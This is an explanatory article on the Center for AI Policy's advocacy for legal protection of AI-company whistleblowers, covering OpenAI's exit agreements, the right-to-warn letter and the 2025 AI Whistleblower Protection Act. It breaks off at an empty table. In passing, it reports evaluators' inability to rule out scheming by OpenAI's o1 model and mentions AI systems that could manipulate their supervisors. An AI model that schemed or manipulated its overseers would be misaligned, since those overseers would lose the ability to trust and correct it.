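# The Center for AI Policy and whistleblower protection for AI employees

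## What the law offered AI employees when insiders asked for a right to warn in 2024

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a nonpartisan advocacy group in Washington, led by Jason Green-Lowe. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby far more freely than an ordinary charity. It wanted Congress to bar AI companies from punishing employees who report safety risks. Such employees are whistleblowers, workers who report wrongdoing or danger at their employer, whether inside the organisation, to the government or to the public.

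### How US whistleblower law works

Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that no law forbids. No general federal law forbids dismissing someone for reporting a danger. Congress has instead written exceptions one at a time, usually for a single industry or subject, and a worker who wants protection has to find one that fits. Each of these laws defines certain reports as protected disclosures and bans employers from retaliating against workers who make them, for example by dismissing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting them. A worker who reasonably believed the report is usually protected even if it was wrong.

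*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025), a report CAIP published with three other nonprofits, lists aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining among the fields that have such a law. In aviation, a mechanic who loses their job for reporting a safety problem has 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, while the aviation regulator looks into the safety problem itself. In 2024, an engineer at an AI company had no equivalent protection.

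That engineer could look to two laws on financial misconduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities violations or certain kinds of fraud to a supervisor or the government. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, protects people who report financial misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or its counterpart for commodity futures, and offers them a reward if their information leads to a successful case. Dodd-Frank does not help someone who has told only their employer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI insiders, notes in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the Supreme Court settled this in *Digital Realty*.

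To get under either statute, an AI employee has to turn a safety warning into a story about investors. Suppose a company promises publicly to test its models before release, skips the tests, and raises money from people who believed the promise. An employee who reports this is arguably reporting securities fraud. But as Wilson and colleagues observe, a company that made no safety promises would have misled nobody, and its employees would have no protection for reporting exactly the same danger. (They attribute the investor theory to a complaint that OpenAI employees made in July 2024, described below. The article they cite for it dates from 2023, and the violations listed in the employees' public letter are all contract terms.)

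State law adds only limited protection. Forty-four states recognise a "public policy exception", under which a dismissal can be unlawful if it offends the public interest. Courts have applied it to whistleblowers, but according to Wilson and colleagues they have required the worker to identify a specific statute that the employer broke. California matters most because around two-thirds of the top 50 AI companies are there, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, by the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025), explains that California's general whistleblower statute protects only reports of law-breaking. A narrower state law on catastrophic AI risks followed in 2025. New York's law also covers reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, without requiring the worker to point to a broken law, but it is of limited use to someone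 who works in San Francisco.

The central gap is that most of these laws protect reports of illegal acts, and in 2024 almost nothing about developing a dangerous AI model was illegal. In an example from Bullock and Arnold, a routine internal evaluation shows that a new model can, with a little coaxing, plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get round, releases the model, and misdescribes the test results in public. An employee reports the real results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires the employee. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find that releasing the model broke a law, because some US criminal statutes are very broad. Beforehand, nobody can be sure that it did, or that the employee has any legal recourse.

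Congress had already protected other workers who report dangers. The law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The risk must be serious and identifiable, but it need not involve a legal violation. The law also protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions.

Specialists told Transformer that general whistleblower laws might cover more AI workers than those workers realise, if they framed their concerns to fit. But this possible protection is a weak inducement to speak, because employees would have to risk their careers before knowing whether a lawyer could persuade a court to accept the framing.

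### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts made employees' position worse. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a worker from revealing an employer's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a current or former worker from criticising the employer, even using publicly available facts.

Since at least 2017, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl. They also had to keep the agreement's terms secret, and if they broke it they were liable for any damages OpenAI suffered. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. A former employee from the early nonprofit years replied that the threat to equity applied only to people employed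 after 2019. Scholl and his co-authors thought more than 500 people might have signed, based on the number of former staff they could identify rather than on known signatures.

Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years working on governance and forecasting. On 11 May he disclosed on LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives press estimates of $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say.

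On 17 May the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper published an account of the exit agreements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the equity provision. Documents leaked to Vox a few days later cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms.

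On 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI released most of its former employees from the non-disparagement terms and told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop the clauses from its standard exit papers. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in its severance agreements, began removing them on 1 June.

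This was a real concession, and Kokotajlo's refusal contributed a good deal to it, but it was incomplete. Quartz reported that OpenAI made an exception for non-disparagement terms that bound both sides. The legal force of the release was also unclear. One former employee, commenting under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, noted that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, and OpenAI had sent an email. Another found that he could now criticise the company but could not mention that he had ever been barred from doing so, and had to write to the HR department for permission.

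OpenAI had conceded nothing on confidentiality, and Kokotajlo remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. The commenter who questioned the email also explained that these terms matter more than the ban on criticism, because the NDA covers anything an employee sees inside the company and non-disparagement terms therefore affect only criticism based on public information. After May 2024, a former employee could call OpenAI reckless but could not safely describe the internal test result behind that opinion.

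### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda, who was still at Google DeepMind. Four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter but did not sign it.

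The signatories started from the information that AI companies hold about the abilities and risks of their systems. The companies had only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Employees could make up the difference, but NDAs stopped them, and whistleblower law did not help: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity." They asked companies to commit to four principles:

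1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay or equity.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise such concerns with the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets.
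4. The company will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In their boldest request, about publishing confidential information, the signatories said employees should remain free to go to the public until their company had an adequate anonymous process. Once it did, employees should try that process first.

The signatories addressed all of these requests to companies. They identified a fault in the law but did not ask for a new law, whereas CAIP asked Congress for a statute. CAIP also asked for less in one respect, since it sought protection for reports made inside the company or to the government, but not to the press. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter's list of voluntary commitments, though Wilson and colleagues describe them as endorsing a call for specific AI whistleblower protections. Wilson and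 colleagues also credit the letter with the removal of OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, which the company had announced twelve days before the letter appeared.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its Integrity Line, a hotline it had opened in April for raising concerns anonymously. Google did not respond to reporters.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

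The lawyer Stephen Kohn then turned to existing law. In a letter dated 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, he asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's agreements. He was writing for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers who had already filed a formal complaint. The main rule he invoked, Rule 21F-17(a), prohibits companies from impeding people who want to tell the SEC about possible securities violations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports that the SEC's whistleblower rules apply to privately held companies as well as listed ones, so they covered OpenAI even though it was private.

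The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. If the agreements did contain those terms, the complaint was strong, and OpenAI's reversal in May would not have resolved it. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned KBR, an engineering contractor, over the wording of a confidentiality statement even though the company had agreed to correct it.

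OpenAI maintained that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to go to any government agency. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who would introduce the federal AI whistleblower bill the following year, wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation (Grassley, 2024). His staff had asked for documents in July and had not received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

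No outcome of the SEC complaint is public. Wilson and colleagues called it unresolved in June 2025, and AIWI, whose case study extends into 2026, knows of no publicly disclosed action. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of public information is poor evidence of whether it acted.

Even a complete victory would have done little for an employee worried about a dangerous model. Rule 21F-17(a) protects only communication with the SEC about violations of securities law. It does not cover a report to another part of the government that a legal product might help someone build a weapon.

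### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, a three-page document. OpenAI (2024) promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern later proved unfounded. But its examples of AI safety concerns were all violations of law, regulation or company policy. This left much the same gap as the statutes, except that the policy also covered breaches of rules the company writes for itself. If an objection to a product launch or research plan alleged no misconduct, OpenAI treated it as a disagreement over a business decision and referred it to the team responsible.

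OpenAI wrote that it "does not prohibit" employees from reporting concerns to agencies that enforce laws. Wilson and colleagues question whether this amounts to a promise not to punish employees who do so, and note that it seems to exclude Congress. Their doubt about punishment is debatable, because OpenAI's general promise against retaliation appears in the preceding paragraph. They have a point about Congress, since it does not enforce laws.

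OpenAI fixed much of this in a longer version from January 2026. OpenAI (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm, names Congress among the outside authorities, and promises to protect employees who report to these authorities without telling the company first. As written, that is more than most state laws offer.

AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's new policy that would make its protections enforceable beyond what statutes already require, and it judged that the usual at-will disclaimers in employment contracts probably overrode the 2024 version. AIWI campaigns for such policies, and its head, Karl Koch, co-wrote the CAIP report, so it is not a neutral party. But it also called the revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's and found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of its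 13 recommendations. Trade secrets remain covered by the confidentiality agreements, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures" (OpenAI, 2026). The value of that exception depends largely on which disclosures the law protects.

Bullock and Arnold likewise point out that OpenAI's promise in May 2024 not to enforce its exit terms did not change the law that had allowed it to propose them, and that any other AI company could still propose the same terms. A court might well refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can still keep people quiet. According to AIWI, as of January 2026 Meta and xAI had not disclosed any assurance that their non-disparagement agreements allow safety warnings.

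## CAIP's case for protecting AI employees, 2024 to June 2025

CAIP first proposed whistleblower protection as a small part of a very large bill. In March 2024 it published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, model legislation that members of Congress could adopt whole or borrow from. Its summary, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), listed permits for AI development, monitoring of hardware, changes to civil liability, a new federal office and emergency powers, but left out whistleblower protection. A month later, CAIP's press release (2024) for the bill's formal launch included it as the last of six key provisions: "Whistleblower protection measures for reporting concerns or violations."

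The word "concerns" suggests that CAIP already wanted to protect employees who reported dangers that broke no rule. The bill would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, giving employees a specialist agency to report to. CAIP's 2025 report on whistleblowers also called for protecting such reports but did not propose a regulator.

On 4 June 2024, the day the right-to-warn letter came out, CAIP published *Influential Safety Researcher Sounds Alarm on OpenAI's Failure to Take Security Seriously* (2024). In it, CAIP applauded a different OpenAI insider, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had allegedly fired for warning about its poor security. CAIP concluded that Congress should regulate the industry, but didn't request any specific measures for people in Aschenbrenner's position.

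Six weeks later, after the complaint to the SEC, CAIP called for a federal law protecting AI employees who reveal "safety, privacy, or other ethical violations" in *OpenAI Employees File Complaint Alleging Violations of SEC Regulations* (2024). No government body enforced the companies' voluntary safety commitments, so CAIP saw whistleblowers as one of the few checks on the companies. It also argued that the law must cover more than illegal acts, because federal safety rules might be years away. Congress had passed Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank only after financial disasters, and CAIP wanted it to act before a disaster in AI.

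The post's point about timing is good, since a whistleblower law tied to safety rules does little until those rules exist. Its claim that the two financial statutes could not protect employees of private AI companies was too sweeping, because the SEC's whistleblower rules also apply to private firms. The phrase "other ethical violations" would have been very hard to turn into law, and by 2025 CAIP had replaced it with significant risks to public welfare and breaches of a company's public commitments.

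Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who wrote to the SEC for the OpenAI whistleblowers, saw more protection in existing law than CAIP did. He held that the public policy exceptions in state law should already cover AI employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). CAIP replied in effect that this protection was too uncertain for employees to risk their careers on it.

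### What insiders know that the government does not

On 19 June 2025 CAIP published its full case in the report by Claudia Wilson of CAIP and colleagues. Her co-authors came from Psst.org, which helps people pool information about wrongdoing; the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank; and OAISIS/Third Opinion, the nonprofit now called AIWI.

The argument starts from information asymmetry, where one side knows far more than the other. Wilson and colleagues give five reasons it is especially bad in AI. Capabilities change fast, models are fairly cheap to steal, and their inner workings are opaque. Government agencies have few qualified technical staff, and Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley distrust each other.

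This list comes from *Silicon Sentinels*, a 2025 article in the Liberty University Law Review by Green-Lowe, Fehrenbach and Reddish, which proposes whistleblower protections to manage both information asymmetry and AI risk. Wilson and colleagues also cite it for their reading of state court decisions and for the claim that whistleblower protection makes an industry's culture more open and law-abiding. Green-Lowe ran CAIP, so the organisation was largely citing its own director on these points.

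In July 2024 CAIP pointed to news that OpenAI had squeezed its safety evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week, the kind of fact that outsiders learn only if an insider tells them. William Saunders, who signed the right-to-warn letter, gave senators another example in September 2024. OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to control systems able to manipulate their human supervisors. The team no longer existed, and Saunders (2024) testified that its leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

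CAIP made a related point that month in *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* (2024), which asked who could vouch for the safety of o1, an OpenAI model that worked through problems in a "chain of thought" before answering. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, believed o1 could not cause a catastrophe by scheming, but said its tests could not definitively rule this out. In the time it had, METR, another evaluator, could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's ability to act autonomously. Users could not see the chain of thought, and some said OpenAI had threatened to ban them for asking about it.

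This example is weaker support for whistleblower protection than it looks, because OpenAI had published the evaluators' doubts in the model card, its safety document. The public knew about the gap in the testing, and no law required OpenAI to close it. CAIP itself complained that releasing an AI model in this state should be illegal and would be under CAIP's model bill.

Two of the five causes also limit what whistleblowing can achieve. The shortage of technical staff in government makes an insider's knowledge more valuable, but it also means that the official who receives a warning may be unable to judge it. Opacity affects insiders too, because a model's developers cannot fully explain its behaviour. But they know which tests they ran, what the results were and which warnings their managers overruled. The case for whistleblowing is strongest for such facts, and weaker for an employee's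 opinion about what a future model might do.

### Whether fear keeps employees quiet

Wilson and colleagues next argue that employees who see a danger say nothing because they expect punishment. As evidence, they cite the public statements of the right-to-warn signatories and an anonymous survey of AI employees by OAISIS/Third Opinion.

The survey evidence is thin, consisting of three quotations with no sample size, percentages or account of how OAISIS found its respondents. The executive summary refers to "anonymous surveys" in the plural, but the report cites only this one, which it lists as upcoming, with full results due in the coming months. OAISIS exists to support AI insiders with concerns, so people who answer its questions may well be more worried than their colleagues. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta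 and Anthropic expressed worry about their employers' approach to AI, but this does not show that they were afraid to speak up.

The problems described in the quotations do not all have the same remedy. One employee expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A law against retaliation deals best with dismissals and demotions, which leave records. It does much less for someone who stops being invited to meetings or gets duller projects, because the employee has to show that these changes were punishment.

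Another believed that an anonymous tip to journalists might work best for urgent and serious concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel if one existed. CAIP's proposed law would have made official channels safer to use, but it would not have created them or protected tips to journalists.

The remaining respondent best supports CAIP's case. This person knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would have breached confidentiality agreements. A statute could help directly by overriding such agreements and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights. CAIP asked for both provisions.

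Evidence on retaliation is better outside AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases where they could name the employee who exposed the fraud, the employee reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly changed. AI researchers are perhaps in a stronger position than most of those employees, because rival companies compete to hire them. But they also tend to hold a lot of equity, and Kokotajlo's case had shown how much of it an employer could put at risk.

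### Whistleblowing as cheap oversight

Wilson and colleagues argue that protecting whistleblowers is an inexpensive way to supervise an industry. Insiders find problems during their ordinary work, so law enforcement can spend less on looking for them. Protection also encourages companies to fix problems themselves. If employees can safely complain to a manager, the company has a chance to act before it faces a scandal, and the manager has a reason to listen if those employees can also safely go to the government afterwards.

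In their work for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the lawyers Bullock and Arnold similarly regard whistleblower protection as a light burden on companies. Such a law does not require a licence or delay a product, and an employer that never punishes people for raising concerns has little to fear from it beyond the cost of some lawsuits.

Wilson and colleagues go further, writing that whistleblowing "has been shown to increase the speed of detection and correction" compared with external monitoring. They cite a 2019 law review article by Sonia Katyal, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which makes a legal argument about how to hold companies responsible for their algorithms rather than measuring the speed of detection.

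Dyck and colleagues measured who detects fraud, and their results moderately support CAIP's case. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%), but still a small share of the total. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%.

The same study found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that financial rewards are a strong incentive to come forward. This is awkward for CAIP, which did not ask for rewards. The findings also apply only partly to AI, because fraud is a familiar offence that leaves a paper trail, unlike a dangerous capability in a new model.

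Calling the protections "cheap" also assumes that somebody is there to act on the reports. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) says that an agency with the power to act on disclosures is as important as the protections themselves. LawAI says in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) that the government's handling of the information may matter even more. Such an agency costs money and needs the technical staff that Wilson and colleagues say the government lacks.

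### The lesson from Boeing

Wilson and colleagues cite aviation as an example of an industry with its own whistleblower law. The law is usually called AIR21, after the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century, which Congress passed in 2000. It protects people who report safety problems and lets them refuse work that they reasonably believe would violate aviation rules. Wilson and colleagues single out this right to refuse work as the part that works well, because it can stop a dangerous activity during an investigation.

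They criticize the Labor Department for enforcing the ban on retaliation far too slowly. They cite John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's plant in South Carolina who complained of retaliation after raising safety concerns. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took nearly four years to finish its investigation. About three more years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath in a deposition. Barnett died by suicide in March 2024, on what was to have been the deposition's third day.

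The safety side of the case went much faster. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) upheld some of Barnett's concerns and found that the plant had lost track of dozens of defective parts. The public got some benefit from his warnings within months, but Barnett waited seven years for a remedy and never received one. AIR21 worked well for safety concerns because a specialist regulator had inspectors and rules to enforce. An AI employee in 2025 would have had no equivalent regulator to tell.

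CAIP drew a narrower lesson from the delay, arguing that whistleblowers should be able to take their cases to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided them within 180 days. Sarbanes-Oxley already has a provision like this, but AIR21 does not. The change would address the delay, although federal litigation is also slow, and a company with Boeing's resources can prolong it. One case is also weak evidence of how long OSHA usually takes.

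Wilson and colleagues draw another lesson from the death of a second Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, after which ten more employees came forward, according to an attorney quoted in Fortune. Each had seen hazards without knowing about the others, which they argue made it easier for Boeing to dismiss them one by one. This is plausible, and Psst.org was set up to solve more or less the same problem. The law had not changed when the ten came forward, so publicity seems to have prompted them to speak up.

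### Trade secrets

Employers often object that whistleblower laws let staff leak valuable secrets. CAIP's website presents the report mainly as an answer to this objection, and Wilson and colleagues give four replies that vary widely in strength.

One argument is that employees can warn of a danger without revealing a trade secret. A company's testing methods might count as a trade secret if they give it an edge over competitors, but a finding that a model is dangerous may not. This argument holds up well enough for a first report, since an employee can tell an agency that a model helped testers plan an attack on a power grid without explaining how the company trained it. The argument is weaker once the company denies the report, because the agency will then want the test prompts and logs, and perhaps access to the model.

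The best reply, which deals with that stage, is that the law can let employees give secrets to the authorities while still forbidding them to tell competitors, the press or the public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal law on the subject, already exempts disclosures to government officials or an attorney, and court filings under seal. But as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge later in the report, the exemption covers only information about a legal violation, so it has the same gap as the rest of whistleblower law. They ask Congress to extend it to significant risks to public welfare.

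They call it "highly unlikely" that a secret given privately to the government would reach a competitor, but offer no evidence. The claim is probably true of a single office with secure systems and a few trained staff, but it is harder to believe of every recipient they have in mind, including Congress. LawAI suggested that California designate a hotline or office for AI disclosures, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

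The third reply, an appeal to precedent, is weak. Wilson and colleagues cite the Process Safety Management rule, an OSHA rule about highly hazardous chemicals that they wrongly describe as a requirement on nuclear facilities. It makes employers share trade secrets with the people who carry out safety work such as accident investigations and audits, and lets employers bind those people to confidentiality. This shows that the law can put safety ahead of secrecy. But the rule has the company hand over the information itself, on its own terms, which is quite different from an employee taking it to the government against the company's wishes.

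Lastly, they say that few whistleblowers are known to have harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets, and that in those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing. They do not say how these cases were counted. Few AI employees had taken technical secrets to the government by 2025, so the small number of cases in other industries is only mildly reassuring about a field where a training method can be worth billions of dollars.

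Their main example is Theranos, the company whose blood-testing technology did not work. The case illustrates well why secrecy should not shield a dangerous product, but it fits CAIP's proposal only in part. CAIP's law would have protected Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker who wrote to a federal regulator, but not Tyler Shultz, another former employee, who was a source for the Wall Street Journal's exposé.

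### Mistaken alarms

Wilson and colleagues accept that an employee can also be wrong. They want courts to interpret "reasonable belief" broadly, so that the law catches every potential catastrophe even if some of the people it protects turn out to be "honestly mistaken". The reasoning is that a great many people could die if a genuine danger is missed, whereas a false alarm leads to an investigation. This is a strong argument if catastrophe is a real possibility. CAIP's restriction to internal and government reports makes it stronger, because a mistaken report that stays inside an agency does a company much less damage than one in a newspaper.

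Wilson and colleagues do not estimate how many false alarms there would be. That could matter a lot in AI, because "reasonable" is harder to judge there than in aviation. A mechanic who thinks a repair is unsafe can point to a manual, but AI has few settled standards of that sort, and experts disagree sharply about which model behaviour is dangerous. Wilson and colleagues mention "the lack of clarity around what is an actual safety concern", but they treat it as a risk to the whistleblower and do not discuss what it would mean for employers or agencies. Their proposal to protect reports of broken public commitments is easier to apply, since anyone can compare what a company promised with what it did.

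Congress could also limit false alarms by setting how serious a danger must be for a disclosure to be protected. The report's own threshold, "significant risk to public welfare", is low and covers potential harm to individuals and to the environment. The "substantial and specific danger" standard for federal employees is somewhat stricter. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* (2026), which two of the report's authors co-wrote, defends that standard, arguing that courts have applied it for decades without making employees wait for a catastrophe. California's 2025 law is much stricter. For safety disclosures, it requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, and an engineer with one worrying test result could rarely be sure of meeting that threshold.

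The right to refuse work drew less attention than other parts of CAIP's proposal, but it was the part most vulnerable to employees' mistakes. Under AIR21, as Wilson and colleagues describe it, a worker who refuses a task must reasonably believe that it would break an aviation law, regulation or standard. They wanted AI employees to be able to refuse any task that they reasonably believed posed a significant risk to public welfare, whether or not it broke a rule. Work continues after a mistaken report to an agency, but a mistaken refusal can delay it. At a company where many employees think the whole enterprise is dangerous, it is hard to say which tasks would be safe from mistaken refusal.

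## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, compared with what CAIP asked for

When CAIP published its demands in June 2025, a bill that met several of them had been before Congress for five weeks. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) (the Grassley bill) on 15 May with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. On the same day, two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which has the same operative wording.

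### Supporters, and CAIP's part

Grassley had worked on whistleblower law for decades. He helped modernise the False Claims Act in 1986, as Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, and later co-wrote the whistleblower provision in Sarbanes-Oxley. Obernolte was a more surprising sponsor. According to Bullock and Arnold, he was the driving force behind a provision in a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The House passed the budget bill a week after he introduced the whistleblower bill. His support suggests that protecting whistleblowers appealed even to lawmakers who wanted less AI regulation. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists eight House sponsors, six of them Democrats.

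Six organisations endorsed the bill, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*: CAIP, the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Jason Green-Lowe said the federal government needed accurate information about the dangers of AI, and that the bill would let people report them without giving up their careers. He added that CAIP "firmly endorses this important and well-drafted bill".

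That endorsement is CAIP's only known role in the bill's introduction. Earlier in May, CAIP expected a whistleblower bill within weeks and planned to lobby other congressional offices for it. It also said three offices had accepted its edits to their AI bills, but those bills dated from the previous Congress. None of this shows that CAIP drafted or changed the Grassley bill, and CAIP's seven requirements cannot have shaped the original text because they came out afterwards.

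The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which handles employment law, rather than the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chaired. On 10 June, 22 groups asked the labor committee's chair, Senator Bill Cassidy, in a letter to prioritise the bill. They argued that employees had often warned about new technologies before regulators did, and that the conduct these employees exposed was often "dangerous but not yet illegal".

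CAIP did not sign. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published the full list of signatories, which includes the other five endorsers and Psst.org, one of the groups that published the June report with CAIP. CAIP was very short of money by then, but there is no public explanation for its absence.

### What the bill would do

The Grassley bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work, so the bill applies well beyond AI companies. A nurse who reported that a hospital's diagnostic software was endangering patients could be protected. The bill excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors.

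The Act protects two kinds of report. One concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. The employee does not have to show that a theft would endanger anyone. This would cover a warning like the one for which OpenAI allegedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, if the employee gave it to someone with the authority to act.

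The other concerns an "AI violation", which can be a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to national security, public health or public safety. The second definition closes the main gap in existing law, since it allows an employee to report a danger when no law has been broken.

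This standard already protects federal employees, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that Illinois applies a similar test to every employee in the state. Bullock and Arnold think it would probably exclude fears of highly speculative future harms. An engineer with an alarming test result should be able to meet the standard, but one who believes on general grounds that the next generation of models will escape human control probably could not.

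The bill protects employees who reasonably believe that what they are reporting is a security vulnerability or an AI violation. They can report to:

- the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, or a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor, or someone else at their employer who they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or deal with the problem

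They do not have to try the company first. The bill also protects people who start, testify in or assist an official investigation.

An employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against someone for a protected report. The ban also covers the terms of "post-employment", which matters because former AI employees may still hold equity their old employer controls.

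An employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the Labor Department, under the procedure in AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law. The employee must show that their report contributed to the punishment, and the employer then has to show that it would have done the same thing without the report. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury, unless they caused the delay in bad faith.

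An employee who wins gets their job back with the same seniority, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The Labor Department or the court can add other remedies. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting.

No contract, company policy or condition of employment can waive these rights. This includes pre-dispute arbitration agreements, in which workers agree in advance to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

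### An engineer who makes three reports

LawAI imagines a model that, with a little coaxing, gives testers extremely effective help in making a biological weapon. Suppose the company plans to release it anyway, with a filter that one of its engineers thinks anyone could bypass. No law forbids the release. The engineer tells her manager, then a congressional office, and finally a journalist.

The bill probably protects her report to the manager, but it covers a failure to respond to a danger, and the company might argue that it had not yet failed to respond when she first raised the problem. She has a good answer if the company already had the test results and had decided to go ahead. Her position would be weaker if she had found the danger that morning and was the first to mention it, although CAIP wanted to encourage this kind of early internal warning.

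The manager tells her the filter is good enough, and she goes to her senator's office. The bill protects this report if she reasonably believes that the danger is substantial and specific and that the filter is an inadequate response. The bill mentions members and committees of Congress but not their staff, though a court would very likely treat a conversation with a senator's aide as a report to the senator. Her confidentiality agreement cannot take this protection away.

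If the company dismisses her for talking to the journalist, she has no claim under the bill, even if everything she said was true and the senator's office had ignored her for months. The company still cannot legally punish her for the two earlier reports, but going to the press has given it a lawful reason to dismiss her, and she would now struggle to win a case based on those reports.

If she were an unpaid outside tester, the AI company would not count as her employer, so it could cut off her access to the model after any of the three reports without breaching the bill.

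### The bill against CAIP's seven requirements

In CAIP's report, Wilson and colleagues called the bill "much-needed" and urged Congress to pass it, but they did not compare it with their own list of seven requirements. The bill fully meets two of them.

| What CAIP asked for | Result | What the Grassley bill offers |
|---|---|---|
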